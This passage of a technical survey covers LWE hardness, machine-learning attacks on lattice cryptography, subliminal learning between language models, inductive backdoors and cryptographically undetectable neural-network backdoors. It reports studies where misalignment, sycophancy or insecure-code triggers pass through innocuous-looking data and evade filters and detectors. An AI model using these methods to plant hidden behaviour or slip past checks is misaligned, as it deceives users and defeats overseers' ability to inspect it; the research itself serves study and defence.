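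The drawback of LWE-based key exchange is that it sends more data. Cloudflare's *Prepping for post-quantum* puts an exchange with the middle version of ML-KEM at 2,272 bytes, against 64 for a modern elliptic-curve scheme. The ML-KEM figure would be far larger if every equation had its own random coefficients. Ring-LWE, a structured form of the problem, gets n equations from one list of n coefficients by shifting the list along for each equation and changing some signs. For n = 256, this replaces 65,536 random numbers with 256. Module-LWE, which ML-KEM uses, arranges such blocks in a k-by-k grid, where k is called the rank. The repetition saves space but gives an attacker a regular pattern that plain LWE lacks.

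### A single periodic neuron

Joan Bruna, Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang defined a continuous version of LWE in *Continuous LWE* (2021). The coefficients are now a list x of d independent Gaussian numbers, and the secret is a direction w of length 1. Each answer is

$$z=\gamma\,(w\cdot x)+e\pmod 1,$$

where e is a small error and "modulo 1" means keeping only the part after the decimal point. The factor $\gamma$ controls how often the answer wraps around as x moves along the secret direction.

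This is very close to the single-index models of the previous section. Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, studied a neuron whose label is

$$y=\cos\big(2\pi\gamma\,(w\cdot x)\big)+\text{noise}.$$

Discarding whole turns doesn't change a cosine, so applying $\cos(2\pi z)$ to a continuous LWE answer z produces a correct label for this neuron, apart from a small error. If z is pure noise, the label is unrelated to x, and no predictor can beat a constant guess. An algorithm that learned to predict the neuron's labels even slightly better than a constant guess could therefore distinguish continuous LWE from noise. For $\gamma\ge 2\sqrt d$, distinguishing them would make it possible to solve worst-case lattice problems on a quantum computer. The argument covers every polynomial-time learning algorithm, including all ways of training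 a network, as long as the noise is no smaller than some inverse power of d.

Gradient methods have trouble with this neuron even when there is no noise. With d = 100 and $\gamma=20$, if a guess has an overlap of 0.99 with the secret direction, the average product of the true label and the guess's prediction is only about $10^{-69}$. As with a parity, a nearly right guess yields predictions that are almost uncorrelated with the labels. The guess must be within about half a degree of the secret direction before the correlation becomes substantial.

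The information exponent doesn't reflect this difficulty. A cosine is even, and its Hermite expansion has a nonzero degree-2 term, so its exponent is 2, the same as for phase retrieval. But here that term is only about $10^{-3425}$ in size. The sample bounds in the previous section assume the link function stays fixed as d grows, but this one oscillates faster.

Song, Zadik and Bruna proved that when the labels have no noise, the LLL lattice reduction algorithm can recover the direction $w$ from $d + 1$ examples in polynomial time. Each label determines $\gamma\,(w\cdot x)$ up to an unknown sign and an unknown whole number. Any $d + 1$ inputs in $d$ dimensions satisfy a linear relation, and their projections onto $w$ must satisfy the same relation. This gives a single equation whose only unknowns are the signs and whole numbers. Its solution corresponds to an unusually short vector in a suitable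 lattice, and LLL finds that vector. Once the signs and whole numbers are known, linear algebra gives $w$.

The efficient algorithm LLL therefore beats gradient descent here, as elimination does for large parities, but it tolerates only exponentially small errors in the labels. If the lattice assumption holds, the neuron is hard for both LLL and gradient descent to learn when the errors are polynomially small. The result that gradient methods fail on clean data applies to networks with ordinary starting weights. Abbe and Sandon's universal network could in principle use SGD to perform lattice reduction, if its designer built that algorithm into it.

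### Transformers trained on LWE data

Since 2022, a group of researchers has tested how well training works on LWE itself. They give a transformer equations that all share one secret and train it to predict their answers. As with parities, training can succeed only if it stores information about the secret in the weights. The researchers then try to recover the secret from those weights.

*SALSA* (Wenger, Chen and colleagues, 2022) recovered secrets of up to 128 entries, of which at most four were 1 and the rest 0, after training on millions of equations. A computer could test all of the roughly 10.7 million ways to place four 1s among 128 positions, so the result was a proof of concept rather than a competitive attack.

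*SALSA PICANTE* (2023) went much further by first applying lattice reduction to the data. With this classical preprocessing, it needed only 4n original equations and recovered secrets of 350 entries with up to 60 ones. There are more than $10^{68}$ such secrets. *SALSA VERDE* (2023) reached dimension 512 and also recovered secrets with entries other than 0 and 1. *Salsa Fresca* (2024) reached 1,024, the smallest dimension in practical use for homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it. It also made the preprocessing 25 times faster and trained the model on a tenth as many examples.

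| Work | Largest dimension n | Secrets | Lattice reduction beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALSA (2022) | 128 | at most 4 ones | no |
| PICANTE (2023) | 350 | up to 60 ones | yes |
| VERDE (2023) | 512 | sparse, with small entries | yes |
| Fresca (2024) | 1,024 | sparse, zeros and ones | yes |

Dimension alone is a poor measure of how hard these problems were. A larger modulus q makes LWE easier if the errors stay the same size, and most of the problems with larger dimensions used moduli far bigger than ML-KEM's 3,329. With a modulus of about that size, VERDE reached dimension 256 rather than 512.

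The preprocessing explains much of the progress after 2022. VERDE found that success depends largely on how often the sum in an equation wraps around the modulus. If it never wraps, the problem is ordinary linear regression with some noise, which gradient descent handles well. Suppose the coefficients are spread evenly between −q/2 and q/2. The sum then stays inside that range two thirds of the time when the secret has three 1s, but only about 18% of the time when it has sixty. Shrinking all the coefficients by a factor of five would raise the 18% to about 74%. Lattice reduction produces new equations with smaller coefficients but larger errors, so the sum wraps far less often, which corresponds to lowering the frequency of the periodic neuron.

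Wenger, Saxena and colleagues (2024) compared the approach with other attacks in *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors*. One test used the parameters of the smallest version of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, but with unusually sparse secrets:

- The transformer attack and a statistical method called Cool & Cruel recovered secrets with 9 to 11 nonzero entries in 28 to 36 hours.
- A meet-in-the-middle attack distinguished equations from noise in under an hour, but only for secrets with up to 4 nonzero entries.
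- A standard lattice attack, known as uSVP, recovered nothing in more than 1,100 hours.

The transformer beat one established attack in this test. But Cool & Cruel did about as well starting from the same sort of lattice reduction and using no neural network, which suggests that the network added little. The benchmark also provides almost no evidence about real keys, because a secret in the smallest version of ML-KEM has around 350 nonzero entries out of 512, rather than the 11 tested here.

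Later work has mostly tried to make the learning step stronger. In *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2025) trained models to add up to 128 numbers modulo as much as 974,269 by changing the mix of training examples and the loss function. In an early application to LWE, they recovered secrets that they rated twice as hard as those in previous work.

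*Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression*, by Alfarano and colleagues, describes the remaining limit more exactly. After lattice reduction, some coordinates still have large coefficients, and earlier models succeeded only if at most three of the secret's nonzero entries fell among them. Larger training sets and repeated examples allowed the models to handle denser secrets. The limit resembles the results on sparse parity, where the difficulty of training also rises steeply with the number of hidden positions the model has to find together. Repeating examples helps here too, although the proofs about repeated batches concern Gaussian single-index models and don't apply to this setting.

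None of these experiments contradicts the conjectured hardness of LWE. They involve special secrets at fixed sizes, and nobody has shown that the attack's running time grows only polynomially with n for ordinary secrets.

### The lattice results of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems, produced with unreleased Claude models. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that the company shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks earlier. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) describes all four as formalised in Lean.

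The main result is a quantum algorithm for structured lattices, which also solves some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, examined it before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, leaving out polynomial factors, as

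$$n^{\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n},$$

where n is the size of each structured block and k is the rank. For a fixed rank this is $n^{O(\log n)}$, the same quasi-polynomial form as exhaustive search for a planted clique. Written as a power of 2 and without constants, $n^{\log_2 n}$ has an exponent of 64 for n = 256 and 100 for n = 1,024. The exponent of an exponential-time attack would quadruple over the same range.

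At the sizes used in practice, the constants and the rank matter far more than this growth rate. CIRG estimates that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few for the new attack to break the smallest version of ML-KEM or of ML-DSA, the corresponding standard for digital signatures. Previously known attacks need vastly less computation, and even those are far from feasible.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA also keep n at 256 and become more secure by increasing k, which appears in the exponent of the running time, so the standards don't grow in the direction where the new algorithm gains its advantage. Before the paper came out, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. He shifted his emphasis in a later update, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), adding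 that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can improve the dependence on rank.

CIRG thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements soon, but does not know whether they will make real systems easier to break. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, since a much smaller quantum computer could break the older systems. It also suggests using the highest security level an application can support and combining schemes that rely on different mathematics. NIST, the US standards agency, has already selected one such alternative, HQC, as a backup. HQC's security depends on the difficulty of decoding noisy error-correcting codes, a problem closely related to LPN.

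By contrast, Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, structured or not. Its other papers strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured systems, and CIRG counts all this as "meaningful evidence" that such systems can resist quantum computers. The failed search deserves some weight because the model had just found a new attack on a related problem. How much depends on how thorough the search was, and CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent on each. CIRG also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but they take only slightly less than exponential time.

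Claude found the new algorithm through mathematical reasoning, not by fitting LWE data. The SALSA transformers train on equations that share one secret, so each new secret requires a new attack. Claude's papers describe a general procedure and prove that it works, though no existing quantum computer could run it at a useful size. The procedure needs no training on any secret, so limits on gradient descent don't determine whether a model can find such a procedure. Anthropic also describes an earlier case with more human direction, in which one of its researchers worked with the model Mythos Preview to develop an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme.

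The hardness proof for noisy periodic neurons relies on worst-case problems about general lattices, so the attack on structured lattices does not affect it. For the same reason, the attack does not affect proposals to use continuous LWE to hide backdoors in neural networks.

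## Hidden signals in language-model training data

No one has computed a statistical or computational threshold for the signals described in this section. The earlier problems each had a defined noise distribution, a planted structure and a size n that could grow. Real language-model training data has no such definition, so nobody can say how training on it compares with either threshold. Experiments can still show whether training picks up a pattern that people and other models failed to find in the same data.

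### A preference passed on through number lists

Developers often train one language model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student can acquire a trait of its teacher from text unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

In a typical experiment, one copy of a language model, the teacher, is given a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that tells it to love owls. The experimenters ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers, and a filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. A second copy of the original model, the student, trains on the remaining replies without the owl prompt. The experimenters then ask the student for its favourite animal.

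*LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (Nature Asia, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 students trained on number lists named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. Control students, whose teacher had no favourite, named the same animal or tree 12% of the time, so training on number lists alone does not produce the preference. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

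Harmful behaviour can spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained a student on number lists from a misaligned teacher. They had removed numbers with negative associations, but the student still gave harmful answers. According to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, one student recommended murder in response to a complaint about a husband. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for *Nature*, told Live Science that he considers accidents of this kind more likely than deliberate misuse at the largest AI companies.

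Cloud and colleagues also tried to find the signal by reading the data. As Hadley and Gultepe (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, language models acting as judges could not identify the trait. The student model could not identify it either when given hundreds or thousands of the examples in its prompt, although training on such examples gave it the preference. Shuffling the numbers within each reply destroyed the signal, so the signal depends on their order and not only on how often each number appears.

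Transfer occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same underlying model. This suggests that the signal comes from accidental connections inside that model, because any capable model should have been able to learn from ordinary associations with owls if the lists had contained them.

### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a single step of gradient descent. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that teacher and student both start from, and let $L$ be a loss that is low when a model has the trait. The teacher acquires the trait by taking one small gradient step, which changes its weights by $\Delta=-\varepsilon\nabla L(\theta_0)$. This shifts its output on an input $x$ by about $J(x)\Delta$, where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights.

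The student now takes one step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. With squared error and learning rate $\alpha$, its weights change by

$$\Delta_S\approx\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\big]\,\Delta,$$

where the average is over whatever inputs the student trains on. The resulting change in the trait loss is about

$$\nabla L(\theta_0)\cdot\Delta_S=-\frac{\alpha}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb E\,\|J(x)\Delta\|^2\le 0.$$

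A square cannot be negative, so to first order the step never moves the student away from the trait, whatever the inputs are about. It moves the student toward the trait unless the change to the teacher had no effect on the teacher's outputs for those inputs.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Suppose its preference for owls is a + 2b, and the number it outputs is 3a − b. The teacher raises a by 0.1 and b by 0.2 to increase its preference for owls, which also raises its number by 0.1. One training step toward this higher number, with a learning rate of 0.1, raises the student's a by 0.03 and lowers its b by 0.01. The student's preference for owls rises by 0.01, although its training data never mentioned owls. If a different student's number were a − b, the same training step would raise a and lower b by 0.01 each, and its preference for owls would fall by 0.01. In a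 real network, these multipliers depend on the weights, so the starting weights matter.

The theorem covers only the first step, after which the student's weights differ from the shared starting weights. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) studies all of training in a small image classifier that Cloud and colleagues also used. The network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights, sees only images of random noise, and learns to match the teacher's three extra outputs. Its digit outputs are never trained, yet across 100 runs it classified real digits with an average accuracy of 55%, compared with 10% for guessing.

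At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the student's gradient with the gradient that would have improved its digit classification. The two were almost unrelated in direction, with the cosine of the angle between them averaging 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction. Two random directions in a space with about 270,000 dimensions, one for each of the network's weights, would typically have a cosine of around 0.002 in size, negative as often as positive. The measured cosine was positive on 78% of steps, and the effects of this slight alignment accumulated over roughly 300 steps.

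Removing the small helpful component from every update reduced accuracy to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs just as well. This shows that the component caused the transfer, but removing it requires knowing the trait in advance. A milder remedy, which held the student's extra outputs near their original values early in training, reduced accuracy only to 49%.

*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) used a similar classifier and varied the teacher's learning rate, which changed how far the teacher moved from the shared starting point.

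| Teacher's learning rate | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 91.9% | 56.8% |
| 0.001 | 96.2% | 49.9% |
| 0.003 | 96.6% | 27.5% |
| 0.01 | 94.8% | 10.4% |

At a rate of 0.01, the teacher was still accurate, and its extra outputs carried about 1.8 bits of information about the digit, nearly the same as when transfer worked. But the student could no longer use that information, because the teacher's weights had moved too far from their shared starting point. Freezing the student's first layer also reduced its accuracy to 15%, while freezing its last layer made little difference. The student evidently learns to represent images as the teacher does, and its untrained digit outputs can use that representation because they started with the same weights as the teacher's.

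### Replications in open models

The theorem assumes that the teacher acquired its trait through a change in its weights. In the best-known experiment, the teacher gets its trait from an owl prompt and has exactly the student's original weights, so the theorem does not directly cover this case. The experiment has given mixed results in open models, whose weights anyone can inspect.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. The addition's capacity depends on a number called the rank. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect was weaker at much lower or higher ranks, and it disappeared when all the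 weights were trained.

Subliminal learning also depended on the system prompt. The original Qwen model named the wolf 8.9% of the time. After training at rank 32 on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it did so 50.4% of the time when tested with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% of the time with an empty one. Most of the effect remained when Nief and colleagues switched on the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt. They conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. Their results may not apply to GPT-4.1, where the original effect was stronger, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

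Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the signal consists of meaningful associations. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the number lists reflected learned associations, such as cats with nine lives, the noise should have obscured them and weakened the transfer. Instead, the shift in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B. This supports the idea that the connections are accidental, though they tried only two models and one way of adding noise.

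The results for Llama conflict. Hadley and Gultepe's Llama students named the target animal almost every time after training on a prompted teacher's numbers, but Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Llama 3.1. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, also saw very little at first. They then produced the effect in Llama by changing only the student's training. Adding 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt worked, and so did training only its embedding matrix, the table that turns words into numbers. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that the data are harmless, since a different training method may produce the effect with the same data.

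### A signal that the model's own weights reveal

Hu and colleagues also showed that the number lists determine the teacher's prompt. Let $s^*$ be the prompt that generated the replies y to the requests x, and let s be any other prompt. The average loss of the original model on those replies, when it reads s first, is

$$\mathcal L(s)=\mathcal L(s^*)+\mathbb E_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\big).$$

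The last term measures how much the model's replies differ between the two prompts. It is never negative and, under mild conditions, is zero only for the true prompt. With unlimited data and computing time, one could find the prompt by trying every candidate.

Someone who has the model and already suspects the right prompt can easily see the difference. Averaged over datasets for four animals, the loss was 0.410 with the true prompt and 0.516 with Qwen's default one. If these losses are per-token averages, as is usual, a thousand tokens of number lists are about $10^{46}$ times as likely under the true prompt as under the default. Someone who doesn't already suspect the right prompt has to search the space of possible prompts, which is difficult.

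Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, makes this search practical. It replaces the system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors and uses gradient descent to find values that make the number lists likely. It then has the same model repeat its system prompt in words, and builds up an answer sentence by sentence, keeping the sentences that lower the loss. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. An earlier method of the same type did so in 7, and seven other prompt-search methods never did, including one that used GPT-5.4-mini to propose prompts from examples and their scores.

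SALVE recovered the trait even from data that had no visible effect on the student under standard training. When Hu and colleagues diluted the data with unrelated numbers, SALVE identified the animal whenever enough signal remained to change the student's behaviour. It was much less reliable when the teacher's bias came from a steering vector (a fixed vector added to the model's internal activity) instead of a prompt.

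For steered teachers, Hadley and Gultepe found a trace of the signal in the gradients. They averaged the original model's gradients over each set of number lists and compared the result with the steering vectors for different animals. The average matched the right animal's vector best, clearly in Gemma and less clearly in Llama. They found no trace in the model's internal activity on the same lists, or in the gradients for prompted teachers. The comparison also requires the steering vectors, which Hadley and Gultepe already had but someone checking an unknown dataset would not.

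In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used no teacher model. They generated lists of uniformly random numbers, which contain no information about any animal. For each number, they estimated how much training on it would push the model toward naming a particular animal, such as the elephant, as its favourite. They then trained a fresh copy on the same lists but left selected numbers out of the loss, and this changed the model's stated favourite. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between training runs of the same model with different random seeds. The only signal in these preliminary experiments was the choice of which numbers to train on, which the researchers made using the model's own gradients.

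Subliminal data hide their signal differently from a planted problem below its computational threshold. In such a problem, no known fast algorithm finds the structure, and for a large parity the gradient at ordinary starting weights contains almost no trace of it. Subliminal data are hard to interpret without the teacher's weights, but a student that shares those weights doesn't have to search, because its gradient already has a component in the right direction. SALVE, which is fast enough to use in practice, can also find the signal once it has access to the model. The judges that Cloud and colleagues used failed to find it, but no one has shown that detectors without access to the model face a computational barrier.

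The detectors' failure does matter for efforts to make training data safe by filtering, because a filter can remove only what its detector finds, and here training used a signal that the detectors had missed. Ordinary training can also fail to use information that is present in the data, as Chauhan and Shah's drifted teachers and Hu and colleagues' first Llama students show.

A shared starting model is not always necessary either. Hu and colleagues describe a method called Logit-Linear Selection, which filters existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It keeps the pairs where a chosen prompt, such as an instruction to flatter the user, most increases a model's preference for the better-rated answer. In their test, a one-billion-parameter model selected 25,000 of 740,000 pairs, and training on them made four unrelated models more sycophantic. Training on similar selections made them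 more misaligned, although the selected pairs look unrelated to the prompt. Whatever these models have in common must be enough to carry the signal, so accidental connections in a single set of weights can't explain every case.

### Facts scattered over many documents

Information can also be hard to notice because no single document contains it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements giving the distance and direction between well-known cities and places identified by codes such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the coded places, and the distances contained small random errors. After training on about 5,000 such statements for each of five places, the model named a place correctly 56% of the time. It could also answer questions about each place's country and its food without writing out any reasoning.

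In another task, the model saw only the results of individual coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The fine-tuned models' answers about the bias were not very accurate in absolute terms, but they differed enough to identify the right coin for 22 of 24 models.

A third task was a form of parity learning. Each example gave the sum modulo 2 of several named variables, and the model had to work out each variable's value. If each input bit records whether a variable appears in the sum, this is the parity problem from the earlier sections, and the secret set is the set of variables equal to 1. GPT-3.5 assigned an average probability of 80% to the correct values. The data were noise-free, so Gaussian elimination would also solve the task. This success was also at a fixed size, so it doesn't show how the required computation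 grows with the number of variables.

As with subliminal learning, the model did worse when it read the examples in its prompt than when it trained on them. On the city, coin and parity tasks it essentially failed with up to 200 examples. But Treutlein and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, which is now an old model, and did not let it reason step by step. A model that can write a program could locate Paris from a few of the distances. Anyone who gathers the documents can work out these facts without a particular model's weights, which is not true of the owl signal.

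In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues described cases where the training data suggest a conclusion without establishing it. They fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. On topics unrelated to birds, it then often behaved as if it lived in the period the names came from, for instance citing the telegraph as a major recent invention. Another dataset contained 90 facts that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. No single fact was harmful or identified him, but a model trained on all of them took on his persona and became broadly misaligned.

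A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model behave differently when a particular input, the trigger, appears. Normally the attacker trains the model on examples that contain both the trigger and the unwanted behaviour. In an inductive backdoor, the model infers both from other examples. Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the protective robot in the later *Terminator* films. When they told it that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's robot. The link between the year and the behaviour came from what the model had learned about the films before fine-tuning, so a search of the fine-tuning data for harmful goals would have found none.

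How well a backdoor extends to new triggers seems to depend on the training examples. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes models trained to write insecure code when they see signs that they are working alongside other AI agents. By one measure, a model trained on many kinds of signs responded to five new kinds 97.6% of the time, compared with 18.5% for a model trained on a narrow set. The broad training set was also larger, so variety may not be the only reason for the difference.

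## Backdoors that cannot be detected efficiently

The computational hardness that keeps encrypted messages secret can also hide tampering with a neural network, because finding the tampering may require solving a planted problem for which no fast algorithm is known.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for screening loan applications. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company may have kept a secret key that lets its holder get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested.

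In their definition, a backdoor consists of two procedures. One produces a classifier and a key, and the other uses the key to turn any input into a similar one that the classifier labels differently. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time test can distinguish backdoored classifiers from honestly trained ones noticeably better than guessing. Distinguishing the two is a detection problem in the earlier sense, with honest models as the null distribution and tampered models as the planted one.

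### Hidden from queries or hidden from the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the bank can only send inputs to the model and read its answers, an attacker can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. No fast algorithm can then find even one input on which the tampered model and the original disagree, so accuracy tests can't detect the backdoor. Having the weights doesn't make such an input easier to find, but someone who inspects them may still notice that the model contains an extra component, because this version of the backdoor doesn't disguise it.

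Hiding a backdoor from someone who has all the weights and the training data is much harder. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it can be done for networks with one hidden layer of cosine neurons, trained by a method called random Fourier features. This method sets the hidden weights to random Gaussian numbers and trains only the output weights. The proof assumes that worst-case lattice problems are hard. Under that assumption, continuous LWE is also hard, and a fast test for the backdoor would solve it. A similar result for ReLU neurons assumes that planted clique is hard.

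In both cases, the attacker runs the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. So even if the company proved to the bank that it ran the right program on the right data, the model could still contain a backdoor, unless the proof also covered the random numbers.

The result also limits what anyone can certify about a finished model. If an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in a training method, no efficient test of the finished model can confirm that it is robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err. Even if the original method guaranteed models with no adversarial examples, the attacker could produce a model that no efficient test can distinguish from them, but for which every input has an adversarial example.

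### How far the theorems reach

The result about weights in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* covers only networks with a single hidden layer whose weights come from a known random distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that this distribution gives the detection problem a natural null hypothesis, and that a single layer avoids the question of how the backdoor's signal would pass through later ones. In practice, developers usually train all the layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the random starting weights would survive that. Their query-based backdoor can survive further training. They prove that one can rewrite any network so that gradient descent never changes it, whatever the loss function. The rewritten network has one extra layer and is larger by at most a constant factor.

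*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the weight-based result to general networks, but only if honest developers also obfuscate their models before release. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that, given two equally large programs with the same behaviour, no fast algorithm can tell which one a rewritten version came from. Cryptographers have good reasons to think this is possible, but the known methods are far too slow for practical use.

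*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a backdoor that needs no obfuscation and works in networks with many layers. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a bounded range. Training can adjust the later layers freely as long as they neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor also works differently, by making two different inputs produce almost the same output, so someone could use it to pass off a forbidden input as a harmless one.

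Even with unlimited computing time, a test for this backdoor has an advantage of at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, leaving out logarithmic factors. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, that is 0.1. The key brings two outputs closer together than any efficient algorithm could without it, by a factor of about

$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}},$$

which is around $10^{27}$ in this example, before a correction for the later layers. Exhaustive search could find such a pair, but that wouldn't prove tampering, because honest networks of this type contain such pairs too.

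Bogdanov and colleagues also criticise the 2022 backdoor for cosine networks. An attacker with the key needs to change an input of d numbers by only about $d^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ can be any small constant. For d = 10,000 and $\varepsilon=0.25$ that is 10, compared with about $\sqrt d=100$ for the adversarial examples that Goldwasser and colleagues expect to occur naturally. But according to Bogdanov and colleagues, an efficient attacker without the key can succeed in these networks with an even smaller change. The 2022 theorem therefore establishes that the tampering cannot be detected efficiently, but not that it lets its author do anything an efficient attacker couldn't do without the key.

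| Result | Networks | Hidden from | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | any classifier | queries | one-way functions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | one random hidden layer, cosine | inspection of the weights | hard lattice problems |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | one random hidden layer, ReLU | inspection of the weights | hardness of planted clique |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | general networks, after obfuscation | inspection of the weights | one-way functions and secure obfuscation |
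| Bogdanov and colleagues | deep, with a fixed random first layer | inspection of the weights, even with unlimited computing | none for hiding; hard lattice problems for the key's advantage |

### Checking one input at a time

A defender may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor. It may be enough to recognise the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this easier task as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

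1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class.
2. Chance picks the trigger, a random input from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the class, which must differ from f on the trigger but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the second function with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

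The defender sees the complete description of the function and can also draw random inputs.

The trigger has to be random. Otherwise the defender could not tell the two functions apart, since either of two functions that disagree on one input could be the original. The attacker also has to choose f before learning the trigger. Suppose the class consists of functions that return 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who already knew the trigger could choose an f that returns 1 on the trigger and a second function that returns 1 on some other input. Whether given f or the second function, the defender would almost always see a function of the same type and an ordinary-looking input on which it returns 0.

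With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the class's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes if the number is above t" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give any one number either label but can't label the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no". Parities of n bits have a VC dimension of n. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters.

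Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\right),$$

so the defender almost always wins when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than 1/VC. If it isn't, the attacker can use inputs whose labels the class can set independently, and change only the trigger's label. Nothing about the other labels then shows that this one is wrong.

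The defender can win by training a new function on random inputs labelled by the suspect function, then using it to predict the label of the input in question. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and raises the alarm if the vote disagrees with the suspect function. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and an $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, each sample can contain about 200,000 inputs. The chance that a sample includes any input the attacker altered is at most about one in five, and if it includes none, the new function errs on at most 0.5% of inputs. With enough repetitions, the defender provably has at least a 98.5% chance of winning.

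### What a fast defender can do

The learning method in this proof takes exponential time. But if a polynomial-time algorithm can learn the class from random examples, whatever their distribution, the defender can use it instead and also run in polynomial time. For example, Gaussian elimination learns noise-free parities, so a defender can protect them in polynomial time even though ordinary gradient descent can't learn them.

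Defence can also be easier than learning, and decision trees are a natural example. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and follows the branch for that bit's value until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. When the inputs are uniformly random, the defender only needs to run the suspect tree once, count the bits it checks before reaching a leaf, and raise an alarm if the count is unusually large.

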